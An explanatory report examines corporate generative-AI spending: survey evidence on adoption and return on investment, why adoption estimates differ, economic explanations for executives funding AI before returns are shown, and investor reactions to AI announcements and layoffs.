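# Corporate AI projects without a demonstrated return: executives, consultants, management books and the productivity evidence

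## Corporate AI projects, who sells them, and what counts as a return

Since late 2022, companies in most industries have spent money on generative AI, software that produces text, code, images or other content on request. Most of it runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some companies begin with a pilot, a limited trial to decide whether to use a tool widely, while others buy access for all their employees at once.

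The return on corporate AI spending is much less clear than the amount spent. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the annual survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), 89% of respondents said their organisations regularly use AI, but only 37% attributed any operating profit to it.

### Three kinds of project

The simplest project is a chatbot licence for all staff. An insurer with 2,000 office workers might buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of OpenAI's chatbot that an organisation administers centrally, and leave each person to work out how to use it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff and contractors, examined 1,764 organisations six months after they had bought it. People mostly used it for writing, communication and pulling information together, and early-career workers sent many more messages than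 senior staff. Any benefit is spread across hundreds of different jobs, a few minutes at a time, which makes it hard to add up. Many companies don't try, and Michael Chui of McKinsey observes that they increasingly treat chatbots as a necessary cost of doing business, like office software.

Other projects build AI into one process. In customer support, for instance, the software reads an incoming complaint, searches the company's help pages and drafts a reply, which an employee checks and sends. The company usually already has figures for the cost of a case or the minutes it takes, so it can compare results before and after the change. Tinkoff and colleagues' respondents most often reported that AI had cut costs in service operations, supply chain management and manufacturing.

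An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to carry out a multi-step task with little human direction. Coding agents are the most familiar example. A programmer describes a fault, and the agent finds the relevant files, changes the code, runs the tests, tries again if they fail, and submits the result for review. This takes a lot of computing, and one in five of the McKinsey respondents said that operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI. Nearly a third (32%) said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build its own with coding agents. This saves the licence fee, but the cost of maintaining the replacement has to be subtracted from the saving.

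Chatbots are still the most common of the three. In the same survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations had moved past trials and were scaling chatbots, compared with about 20% for coding agents and a similar share for other agents.

### Who sells what

Model developers train the language models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI dominate this work in the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). Developers charge a subscription per user or a price per token (a fragment of a word), so they earn more as clients use more. Cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft rent out the data centres.

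Software vendors add the models to products that companies already use for accounting, sales or customer service, and either charge separately for the new features or raise the product's price. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen and suggest that added AI features may be part of the reason.

Strategy consultancies such as McKinsey sell advice on where to use AI, in what order, and how to reorganise work around it. Two leaders of QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI business, helped write the firm's survey, a connection that matters when the survey is cited as neutral evidence. Systems integrators connect the new software to a client's existing databases and programs, and charge by the hour or by the project. Large firms often sell both services.

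The client's executives approve the budget and earn salaries, bonuses and shares. Its staff earn their wages whether or not the tool saves them time. Sellers earn no less if the client's profit does not rise, at least until the client declines to renew, unless the contract includes an outcome-based fee, which depends at least partly on agreed results.

### ROI, productivity and EBIT

Return on investment (ROI) is financial benefit minus cost, divided by cost, over a stated period. If a company spends $450,000 in a year on chatbot licences and training, and can trace $540,000 of lower costs and extra margin to the chatbot, the ROI is (540,000 − 450,000) / 450,000, or 20%. The ROI would be zero if the benefit were $450,000, and −33% if it were $300,000.

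Productivity is output per unit of input, most often sales or value added per worker or per hour. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, uses sales per employee. Higher productivity does not necessarily mean higher profit. A team that finishes its reports an hour earlier has become more productive per hour, but the company still pays the same salaries.

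EBIT, or earnings before interest and taxes, is a common measure of a whole company's operating profit, but it is a coarse way to judge one project. If the company in the example has an EBIT of $100 million, the $90,000 it gained from its chatbot is less than 0.1% of that, so even a good investment would be too small to notice.

These definitions make it possible to separate three statements that people often treat as one.

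- No return was measured. Nobody compared benefit with cost, and the true return could be anything.
- The measured return was about zero. Somebody made the comparison, and the benefit roughly covered the cost.
- The project lost money. Somebody made the comparison, and the benefit fell short. This is common in a first year, when a company pays for set-up and training before much benefit arrives, and it's the reason for stating the period.

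The phrase "no effect on profit" is especially ambiguous. Read literally, it means the project had no benefit, so its ROI was −100% if it cost anything. But people also use the phrase for projects that broke even or had an effect too small to detect.

Headlines about McKinsey's 2026 survey differed widely. ITPro said enterprises were finally reporting benefits, while noting that the 37% was unchanged from a year earlier. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* presented the same unchanged figure as good news. Enterprise DNA, which sells AI agents, ran its page *McKinsey* under the headline "Only 6% See Real Returns".

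That 6% consists of 92 respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's EBIT to AI and call its value significant. For the company with the $100 million EBIT, 5% is $5 million. By this standard, a chatbot project that earned 20% on its cost would have no "real return", and neither would the projects of the other 31% of respondents who reported some gain in EBIT.

The remaining 63% are harder to interpret because they may include companies that checked and found nothing, lost money, or never looked. The last group is probably large. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the 92 high performers were twice as likely as other respondents to have a defined process for measuring AI's impact, so at most about half of the others can have one.

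Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives reported no effect of AI on sales per employee over the previous three years, but here too, executives could give that answer whether or not they had checked. The same doubt applies to the widely repeated claim that 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. Even the 37% is a matter of opinion and, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*, is not an estimate of what earnings would have been without AI.

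### Why adoption estimates differ more than tenfold

Yotzov and colleagues found that published estimates of how many companies use AI differ by more than a factor of ten. The estimates they list range from 3% of American firms, in data for 2019, to McKinsey's figure of 88% of organisations in 2025.

Six years of growth explain part of that gap, but it is almost as wide between two surveys from the same summer. The US Census Bureau's rate was 9.7% in early August 2025, according to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), days after McKinsey finished collecting the answers behind its 88%.

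Much of the difference came from the wording of the questions. The Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording aimed to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails. McKinsey counted regular use in at least one business function, so a multinational could be included even if only one marketing team used AI regularly. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed its wording to "in any of its business functions". By December its rate was about 18%, and McKinsey's figure was five times the Census figure, down from nine times.

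The two organisations also survey very different people. The Census survey gets about 20,000 responses a round from a sample that resembles the population of American firms, 57% of which have fewer than five employees (Allen, 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note). McKinsey's 2025 figure comes from 1,993 people at all levels of their organisations (McKinsey, *Agentic AI advances*). In the 2026 edition, 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which does not correct the tilt towards big companies. Big companies use AI more. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, averaged six rounds of Census data up to early October 2026 and found that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23.3% of those with one to four.

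Adoption rates also depend on whether firms are weighted equally or by employment. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, the adoption rate is 10% when firms are weighted equally and 91% when they are weighted by employment. The Atlanta Fed weights its survey of executives, which forms the American part of Yotzov and colleagues' data, by employment, and the survey's adoption rate was 78% in November 2025.

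Allen thinks this figure is so far above the Census Bureau's 18% probably mainly because the surveys differ in their samples and unit of analysis. A later figure suggests that Allen overstates the effect of these differences. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts the employment-weighted Census rate at 32%, so weighting accounts for less than a quarter of the gap between 18% and 78%. Most of the rest probably comes from who answers and what they take "using AI" to mean. Allen suggests that firms used to the old Census question may still report only substantial use, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their company uses AI.

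| Source | Estimate | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, old wording | 9.7% | August 2025 | US firms using AI to produce goods or services |
| Census Bureau, new wording | 18% | December 2025 | US firms using AI in any business function |
| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | 32% | November 2025 to January 2026 | The same, weighted by employment |
| Household survey in Allen | 41% | November 2025 | US workers using generative AI at work |
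| Ramp index in Benaich | 55.9% | September 2026 | US businesses on Ramp's spending platform that paid for AI that month |
| Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 | Firms in four countries, as reported by executives |
| Atlanta Fed survey in Allen | 78% | November 2025 | US firms, weighted by employment |
| McKinsey | 88% | June to July 2025 | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function |

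The newest Census figure is 25.0% of US employer businesses, for the two weeks to 1 November 2026. It appears in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's running compilation of the Census results, which starts at 17.3% in mid-November 2025. Since 19 October 2026 the Census Bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI, because of an executive order. The rate was 24.6% in the last round before the change and 24.2% in the first round after, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people.

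The Census survey is the best American source for the share of businesses that use AI, as Allen also concludes. Official statistics elsewhere show similar levels. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) cites 2025 figures of 20.0% of enterprises in the European Union and 20.2% in the OECD's series. McKinsey's number is better read as the share of respondents, many of them at large companies, who know of some regular use of AI where they work.

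None of these rates measures how much a company uses AI. In the Census working paper, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week. The rates also don't show what a company wanted from AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), which proposes a typology of AI use in organisations, tabulates studies of Danish firms, of British firms, and of firms and workers in the US and Europe. These studies record adoption but not its objective, which leaves no benchmark for judging a return.

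### From ChatGPT to agents, 2022 to 2026

- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT to the public.
- September 2023: The Census Bureau begins to ask businesses about AI. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, gives the first result as 3.7%.
- 2024: The share of McKinsey respondents who report AI use in their organisation reaches 78%.
- Summer 2025: That share rises to 88%, but only 7% say their organisation has fully scaled AI, according to IDM's *McKinsey*. At organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 27% report scaling agents.
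- March 2026: ChatGPT Enterprise customers generate about seven times as much text as in June 2025. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the overwhelming majority of it to ordinary chat and other uses without agents.
- May to June 2026: The share of respondents at those large organisations who report scaling agents reaches 40%. At smaller ones it stays at 22%.
- September 2026: More than half of the businesses in Ramp's index pay for AI. By October, the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes, Anthropic has become the provider that most of them pay for.

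Agents came into wide business use during 2026, mainly at large companies. Over that year, the share of McKinsey respondents who attributed any EBIT to AI did not change. Sixty percent expected their organisation to spend more on AI in the following year.

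## Why executives commit money before a return is shown

IBM's *CEOs Double Down on AI While Navigating Enterprise Hurdles* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 chief executives conducted between February and April 2025. Sixty-four percent acknowledged that the risk of falling behind drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. Respondents said that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return and 16% had spread across the whole company. They still expected the growth rate of their AI investment to more than double within two years.

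There are four common explanations for why executives fund AI projects before a return is shown. They may take their rivals' spending as evidence that AI works, fear for their own careers, want their company to look modern, or spend a small sum to find out whether a larger investment is worthwhile. More than one of these can apply to the same decision.

### Learning from rivals

A company that can't judge a technology for itself may look at what other companies have done. This is often sensible, but it can lead a whole industry to the wrong decision. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that this can happen through an information cascade, in which people who have seen others decide first do best to copy them and disregard their own evidence.

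Suppose firms decide one after another whether to buy an AI system. The system is equally likely to be valuable or worthless, and it costs half of what a valuable system would bring in. Each firm makes a private assessment, which is right 60% of the time. It can see whether earlier firms bought, but not their assessments or results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the firm tosses a coin.

Now suppose the system is in fact worthless.

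- Firm 1 has only its own assessment. With probability 0.4 the assessment is wrongly positive, and the firm buys.
- If Firm 1 bought, Firm 2 can infer that Firm 1's assessment was positive. Firm 2 buys if its own assessment is also positive (0.4). If it is negative (0.6), the two cancel out and Firm 2 tosses a coin. It therefore buys with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.
- The probability that both buy is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. By the same reasoning, the probability that both decline is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.
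- In the remaining 0.24 of cases one buys and the other declines. Their decisions cancel out, and Firm 3 is in the position that Firm 1 was in.

If the first two firms both buy, Firm 3 buys too, even if its own assessment is negative. It knows that Firm 1's assessment was positive and that Firm 2's probably was. Even with its own negative assessment included, it puts the chance that the system is valuable at 53%, and anything above 50% justifies the price. Firm 4 learns nothing from Firm 3's purchase, because Firm 3 would have bought either way. Firm 4 is therefore in the same position as Firm 3 and also buys, as does every firm after it.

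The herd ends up wrong with probability 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.48), or about 37%. A firm that ignored the others would be wrong 40% of the time, so hundreds of firms deciding in turn do barely better than one firm deciding alone. If 101 firms had instead shared their assessments and followed the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time. If each assessment were 80% accurate, the herd would still be wrong in 14% of cases. Herds also form quickly, and the chance that none has started after ten firms have decided is below 0.1%.

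The firms in this example never see each other's results. In reality, firms do hear about each other's results, provided that somebody has measured them. When early buyers don't measure their return, later buyers have little evidence except that others bought. Vendors' success stories don't make up for this, because vendors choose which customers to write about.

Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that a small amount of new public information can reverse a herd that rests on so little evidence, which is how they explain fads. Yet most of McKinsey's respondents in 2026 expected to spend more on AI, despite the widely repeated claim that 95% of organisations got no return. This counts against a pure cascade, although executives may have disbelieved the claim or thought that newer models had made it out of date.

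Companies can also move together without copying each other. *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) distinguishes true herding from "spurious" herding, in which people react separately to the same public announcement. The release of ChatGPT was such an announcement. When companies do learn from each other, they may learn about the technology itself as well as who has bought it. Dahlke, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Epidemic Effects in the Diffusion of Emerging Digital Technologies*, found that AI adoption spreads in tight clusters, partly through strong direct ties through which companies share deep knowledge of the technology.

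Experiments can help show whether firms copy their competitors or adopt the same technology independently. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) used a Bank of Italy survey of around 3,000 firms, most of which substantially underestimated how many competitors already used AI and robotics. They told a random half of the firms the true adoption rates. Those firms then planned to adopt more robotics, but their plans for AI changed little, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. This may be partly because about half of the firms already expected to adopt AI by 2027.

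A larger experiment did find an effect on AI investment. *Innovation Across Borders* ran from 19 November to 15 December 2025 as part of a European Central Bank survey in 12 EU countries. For every percentage point that firms raised their estimate of the share of domestic competitors that would invest in AI, they raised their own expected investment rate by 0.57 points. Their estimates for foreign competitors had no such effect. If firms had mainly treated a competitor's investment as evidence that AI works, foreign competitors' investment should have mattered too. The result fits better with a fear of losing customers to rivals in the same market.

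The fear of falling behind competitors can be reasonable even if AI never raises anyone's profit. In an experiment within a large survey of German firms, Menkhoff found that firms already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had adopted it. A company that doesn't adopt AI may then lose sales, while the companies that do pass much of their gain on to customers.

Menkhoff also gave firms information about documented productivity gains from AI. Respondents became more optimistic about the technology, and a year later firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the respondent had a lot of authority over decisions. This evidence is stronger than that from the other two experiments because it covers what firms did, not only what they planned. It also suggests that executives respond to evidence about returns when they receive it.

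### Protecting a career

In the cascade model, executives copy others because they believe the others are probably right. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) describes reputational herding, in which managers copy others to protect their reputations, even when their private information indicates that the investment is bad. This can be rational for the manager but wasteful for everyone else.

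An example with invented numbers shows how the two interests can differ. A chief executive privately thinks that a $5 million AI programme has a 30% chance of returning $10 million, so the company should expect to lose $2 million. Every rival has bought a similar programme.

Suppose a chief executive's rivals have bought AI, and such programmes have a 70% chance of failing. If the executive buys it too and it fails, the board blames the technology, and the executive loses, say, 1 point of reputation. If it succeeds, nobody is surprised and the executive's reputation stays the same. If the executive refuses and the rivals' programmes succeed, the executive is the one who missed AI and loses 10 points. If they fail, the executive gains 2 points for good judgement. The average loss is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points from buying and 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6 points from refusing, so the executive buys.

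Scharfstein and Stein thought herding required the assumption that able managers' private information is more alike than that of poor managers, which would make agreeing with others look like a sign of ability. In a published comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that managers in the model herd without this assumption, except in degenerate cases, so the theory is more general than it first appeared.

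The consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 2,360 executives, including 640 chief executives, for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026). Half of the chief executives said that their job stability depends on "getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". BCG's accompanying article recasts this as a belief that their job is on the line if AI does not pay off.

Getting the strategy right can also mean refusing a bad project. If boards dismissed executives whenever AI failed to pay, failing alongside everyone else would no longer protect them, which is the usual reason for reputational herding. They would then have more reason to avoid doubtful projects, or to report a flattering return on them.

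BCG also asked chief executives to choose the statement that best described their feelings about investing in AI. In the UK, 26% chose "Pressured to act or risk falling behind", compared with 23% in the US, 8% in Greater China and 3% in India. In all four, more chose "Confident that AI will pay off", including 44% in the UK and 76% in India. BCG suggests that closer scrutiny by investors may explain the greater pressure in the West. Confidence may be the safer answer to give, though, since chief executives who invest to protect their position are unlikely to say they doubt the investment.

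Some of the pressure seems to come from boards. BCG's *Split Decisions* (2026) surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 board members in March 2026. About 60% of the chief executives thought their board was rushing AI, and one wished directors would "stop watching the fake business news in the media". On average, chief executives believed 35% of their performance evaluation depended on hitting AI ROI targets, while board members put the share at 27%. Three-quarters of the respondents represented private companies, so worry about the share price can't be the only cause.

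BCG adds that directors who know less about AI feel more urgency. The evidence for this is weak, because only about 2% of the directors, or five or six people, seem to have described themselves as uncertain of their AI knowledge.

BCG's *AI Isn't Keeping CEOs Up at Night, but It Should* (2026) found that AI was not a primary source of stress for chief executives, which is some evidence against the idea that they are afraid. Career concerns may still influence their choices without causing them much stress, but "half of CEOs fear for their jobs" overstates what the earlier survey found.

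The same safety in numbers can also protect workers lower in the company. *Coordinated Shirking in Technology Adoption* (2025) applies a model of technology use to generative AI. In the model, workers who discover that a technology is flawed may keep using it because they don't expect anyone to punish them. Their managers then hear less about the flaws than they should.

### Seeking legitimacy

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organisations often copy others when they face uncertainty. If managers don't understand a technology well, or can't say exactly what they want from it, they imitate organisations that seem legitimate or successful. A practice copied this way may spread whether or not it makes anyone more efficient.

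Here the organisation benefits more than the individual manager. A bank with an AI strategy may find it easier to recruit graduates or reassure a large client, even if the strategy has not changed how the bank works. Consultants and business authors can help spread this management fashion by strengthening the belief that a modern company needs an AI strategy.

If legitimacy is an important motive, visible signs of AI adoption, such as new job titles, should spread faster than the use of AI. According to IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026), 76% of organisations surveyed in 2026 had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. Yet the chief executives said only 25% of their workforce used AI regularly. In BCG's survey of boards, fewer than 10% of chief executives and directors thought a chief AI officer should lead AI strategy.

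Most large companies in IBM's survey have appointed a chief AI officer, but hardly anyone in BCG's survey wants to put that officer in charge. This looks like imitation, though there are other explanations. Some companies may have given their chief data officer a new title. Others may want the chief AI officer to control security and costs while the chief executive sets the strategy, which would be a sensible division of labour once AI agents start acting on company systems. The share of companies with the post has also risen so steeply that the two surveys behind that comparison may not have covered similar companies.

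Copying a respected company can spread good practices as well as useless ones. To show that legitimacy was the motive, a researcher would need to find companies that kept the post, or a target for staff use of AI, after learning that it did nothing for the business.

### Buying an option

An executive can also have a good financial reason to spend before anyone has shown a return. Like a financial option, a pilot gives the company the right, but not the obligation, to make a larger investment later. It can be worth funding even if most pilots turn out to be worthless.

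Suppose a pilot costs 1. There is a 20% chance that it reveals a good project, which costs 4 more and pays 10. Otherwise the company stops. The expected value is

0.2 × (10 − 4) − 1 = +0.2.

If the company commits the full 5 at the start, the expected value is

0.2 × 10 − 5 = −3.

The pilot is worth running if the chance of success is above one in six, while full commitment requires a chance above one in two. A company that runs ten such pilots and has two successes spends 10 on the pilots and 8 on expanding the two good projects. It receives 20, for a profit of 2 and an ROI of 11%, even though 80% of its pilots would be correctly counted as failures in a survey.

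IBM's finding that 25% of initiatives met expectations could therefore reflect either a well-run set of experiments with a few large successes or a great deal of waste. It is impossible to tell which without knowing the cost of the failures and the value of the successes.

The calculation holds only if the company finds out whether each pilot worked and acts on the answer. Small lapses in either can turn the expected gain into a loss.

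| What the company does | Expected value per pilot |
|---|---|
| Evaluates every pilot correctly and expands only the good ones | +0.2 |
| Evaluates correctly, but lets each failed pilot run on at an extra cost of 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Never evaluates, and expands nothing | −1 |
| Expands all the good projects and half of the bad ones | −1.4 |
| Never evaluates, and expands everything | −3 |

If the company mistakes one bad pilot in 16 for a good one and expands it, the expected gain disappears. An enthusiastic project team reporting on its own work could easily make that many mistakes. A failed pilot that nobody stops is just as damaging once its extra costs reach a quarter of the original budget.

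BCG asked all 2,360 executives in its survey what they planned to do if their AI investments did not produce the desired financial impact in the next 12 months. Six percent said they would pull back, 70% would "stay the course/make strategic changes", and 24% would add resources or hire outside experts. BCG presents the last two groups together as 94% continuing to invest.

The middle answer combines two very different plans. One is to close failed projects and move the money to better ones, a strategic change that the option argument recommends. The other is to continue regardless, which gives up the option the company paid for. The 24% who would spend more after a disappointing year are harder to defend, unless they have a specific reason to think that training or better data would fix the problem. BCG, which sells outside expertise, did not need to separate these cases to make its point.

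Twelve months may also be too short for some projects to show a return. Because AI models improved so much during 2026, a failed pilot from 2024 is weak evidence of what an agent can do now. That improvement is a reason to run a new pilot, but it doesn't justify continuing to pay for the old one.

The example also leaves out two disadvantages of running a pilot now. In IBM's 2025 survey, half of the chief executives said the pace of investment had left them with disconnected, piecemeal technology, and a pilot that looks inexpensive on its own may add to that problem. The proper comparison is also often between a pilot now and one next year, when the company could learn from others' failures. A company loses little by waiting if early adopters publish honest results and competitors aren't taking its customers. When those results are missing, more companies have to run their own pilots to find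 out what works.

### Experience with remote work

Early AI projects cost some companies less than others. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, argues that companies that adopted remote work during the pandemic found it easier to adopt generative AI later because they had already invested in cloud systems, data and security, and had hired people with the technical and managerial skills to run them.

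Using nearly all US online job advertisements, Schubert estimates that a 10-point increase in the remote share of a firm's advertisements in 2021–2022 raised the share mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 percentage points. The estimate was 0.7 points in a comparison of occupations within the same firm.

A correlation between remote work and AI use could arise simply because technology companies tend to adopt both. Schubert therefore looks at firms that were under pressure to offer remote work because they recruited in the same places as other firms that offered it. But those other firms may also have been early users of AI, so pressure to copy them could be part of the effect. Schubert gets similar results using long commuting times before the pandemic, a different source of pressure that is less open to this objection.

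In the option example, if earlier investment lowers the cost of expansion from 4 to 3, the expected value of a pilot rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A company that has made that investment might reasonably start a pilot while a competitor waits, even if their executives are equally cautious. Two companies with similar systems might also adopt AI at the same time without either copying the other.

Schubert found a substantially larger effect at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes such an order as a sign that remote work had been unproductive, and suggests that these firms used AI to compensate. These findings do not show that the AI investments earned a return, because the job advertisements run only to September 2024 and show whether a firm wanted AI skills, not what it earned from them.

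### What executives' answers cannot prove

In IBM's survey, 64% of chief executives said fear drives them to invest in "some technologies" before they understand the value. This is probably the most direct admission that companies do this, but the question did not single out AI. Only 37% of the same executives thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", and 65% said their organisation was favouring AI uses on the basis of ROI. Many of them must have said both that fear drives some of their spending and that ROI guides their choice of AI projects.

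"The risk of falling behind" fits all four explanations. An executive who cites it might think that rivals have probably discovered something useful, or might worry that the board will ask awkward questions, that the company looks old-fashioned, or that it will have no tested projects ready when the technology improves. Executives who have already approved the money also have good reason to remember their motive as a respectable one.

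Executives give different accounts of returns depending on who asks and how. The accounting and consulting firm EY surveyed 534 senior US leaders in April and May 2026 for *C-Suites Pivot from AI Adoption to Unlocking Value* (2026). Of those whose organisations were investing in AI, 98% said they had seen a positive ROI. But Dan Diasio, EY's global AI consulting leader, says in The Information's *Businesses Still Don’t See AI Returns, Consulting Exec Says* that companies are still not seeing substantial revenue gains or cost reductions. Even so, he says he has not met a client who wants to slow spending.

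Both accounts could be true. A small project can earn a positive ROI without adding noticeably to revenue, and executives may count saved time as a benefit before it has reduced any cost. Respondents may also have said yes if just one of several projects had paid off. But only 64% said their organisation monitored its token use and had clear limits on the cost, so at least a third of the leaders reported a positive return from an organisation without full control of a major expense. Diasio's account is more believable about large effects, partly because a consultant has little to gain from saying that clients' AI spending disappoints.

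Julie Sweet, the chief executive of the consultancy Accenture, similarly told analysts that AI had won the attention of chief executives and boards faster than any technology in decades, but that its value had been "underwhelming for many" (Bardia, *Accenture sees slower days, underwhelming AI returns*).

Most of EY's respondents were worried about spending on tokens. Yet among those using tools that need tokens, 37% said the cost had led their organisation to consider expanding its use of AI, while 15% were considering a reduction. Bills can rise because nobody controls a tool's use or because staff find it useful.

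Plans for future spending deserve the same caution. A year earlier, 35% of leaders in EY's survey had expected their organisation to be spending at least $10 million on AI by 2026, but only 23% said that it was. Eighteen percent had planned to devote at least half of their total budget to AI, but only 3% had done so. Executives who tell BCG that they will keep investing may likewise spend less than they plan.

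Company records would reveal more about executives' motives than another survey. If executives are treating pilots as options, they would be expected to stop most of them, and the stopped pilots would have worse results than the expanded ones. If they are protecting their careers, they would be expected to stop a project less quickly when competitors are still running similar ones, even if their own figures are poor. Few companies publish enough for outsiders to test either explanation.

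## How investors respond to AI announcements, layoffs and false claims

Chief executives of listed companies receive much of their pay in shares, and boards judge them partly on the share price. This gives executives a reason to tell investors about an AI project whether or not it earns anything. Investors can rarely check whether it does, because a single project is usually too small to show up in a company's published accounts. They have to judge from what the company announces, such as a new AI system, a partnership with a model developer, or layoffs that it attributes to AI.

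### What investors can learn from an announcement

An AI announcement is informative only if companies with a working AI project are more likely to announce one than companies without. Suppose each company in an industry is worth 100 without a working AI project and 110 with one, and 30% of companies have one. Investors who can't tell which ones do will value every company at 103.

If all the companies with a working project announce it, and half of the others claim to have one too, the chance that an announcement is true is

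0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 46%.

An announcement then lifts the share price from 103 to 104.6. Only companies without a working project stay silent, so a silent company's share price drops to 100. To avoid that drop, more companies without a working project will make announcements. Once they all do, the chance that an announcement is true falls back to 30%, and every company's share price returns to 103.

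An announcement stays informative only if making it is harder or riskier for a company whose project doesn't work. A press release is equally easy to issue either way. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) adds that generative AI has made it easy to write a sophisticated description of a company's technology, whatever the technology can do. A promise to cut operating costs by $40 million within a year is harder to fake, because investors can check the company's accounts to see whether costs fell.

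A large AI budget is weaker evidence of a good project than it seems, because a company with a bad project can spend just as much. The budget shows that executives believe in AI, or want investors to think they do.

### AI on earnings calls

Executives of listed companies present quarterly results to analysts on earnings calls. For the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), Serdar Ozkan, Aakash Kalyani and Nicholas Sullivan analysed about 490,000 transcripts of these calls, from 5,198 US companies between 2000 and 2025. They searched for words such as "efficiency", then used a language model to determine, among other things, whether each sentence was about AI, according to Monsanto's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls*.

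The share of productivity sentences that were about AI rose from 1.5% in the last quarter of 2022 to 15.6% three years later. About 95% of the AI sentences described future gains, compared with 74% of the other productivity sentences. These figures imply that fewer than 1% of all productivity sentences in late 2025 described a gain from AI that had already happened.

Legal protection for forecasts doesn't explain why sentences about AI were so much more likely than others to be about the future. US law gives companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts if they add suitable warnings, but not over false statements about past results. This gives executives a legal reason to prefer forecasts, but the same protection covers forecasts that have nothing to do with AI. Either the gains from AI had mostly not arrived or companies had not measured them, and it isn't possible to tell which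 from the transcripts.

CIO Dive reports that the economists conclude the measurable effects "remain mostly ahead", which assumes the forecasts will come true. *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of AI sentences about future gains has held steady since 2023, so executives were still mostly forecasting two years later. However, the later forecasts may be about new projects. A better test would check whether the companies that forecast gains in 2023 reported them by 2025.

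Kalyani argues that companies are acting on their optimism about AI, because those that speak positively about it have also increased their investment and research spending. The team did not find this correlation when it first looked in 2024. But Lichtenberg also cites a San Francisco Fed study which found that the extra investment was concentrated among the largest technology firms building AI infrastructure. Those firms earn money by selling AI, so their spending is poor evidence that an insurer or a retailer will profit from buying it.

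### Share prices after AI investments and layoffs

Researchers use event studies to measure how investors react to an announcement. They compare a share's price movement around the announcement with the movement expected from the wider market. If a share rises 1.5% on a day when its usual relation to the market implies a 1% rise, the abnormal return is 0.5%.

Event studies have not found a reliable share-price gain from announcing AI investment. *Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value*, which predates ChatGPT, examined 119 announcements by 62 listed firms and found that share prices fell by 1.77% on the day of the announcement. The fall was larger for firms with weak information technology, which suggests that investors doubted those firms could make AI work. In *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns*, Kurter and Bhatti studied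 138 announcements by large British companies between 2019 and 2023 and found a slightly positive effect that was not statistically significant.

Mark Ma, who studies business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and colleagues examined hundreds of AI investment and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years (Ma, 2026, *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity*). The average share-price reaction to layoffs that companies attributed to AI was close to zero, and for more than half of these layoffs it was negative or close to zero.

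That reaction is surprisingly weak if AI can do the work. Consider a company worth $10 billion that cuts 500 jobs costing $160,000 each a year. It saves $80 million a year, or $60 million after tax at 25%. If the saving were permanent and investors discounted it at 10% a year, it would be worth $60 million / 0.10 = $600 million, and the share price should rise by 6%. If the price doesn't move, investors had already expected the cuts, thought the company would lose output or have to rehire, or took the layoffs as a sign of weak demand. An average reaction can't show which explanation applies, and it may combine large gains at some companies with large losses at others.

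Other counts look worse for the companies, but they are less reliable. Fortune (2025) reported that Goldman Sachs analysts found share prices fell by an average of 2% after recent layoffs that companies had attributed to benign causes such as automation. Investors had traditionally welcomed such layoffs. In May 2026 CNBC counted 23 S&P 500 companies that had tied layoffs to AI. Briefs, a newsletter, reports that 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price, by an average of about 25%.

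The 25% figure leaves out the ten companies whose shares had not fallen, so it isn't the average result of announcing AI layoffs. Some of the announcements were also many months old by then. Shares in Salesforce, which sells business software, were down about 32% since it cut 4,000 jobs in September 2025, but investors had meanwhile been selling software shares generally because they feared AI-powered competitors.

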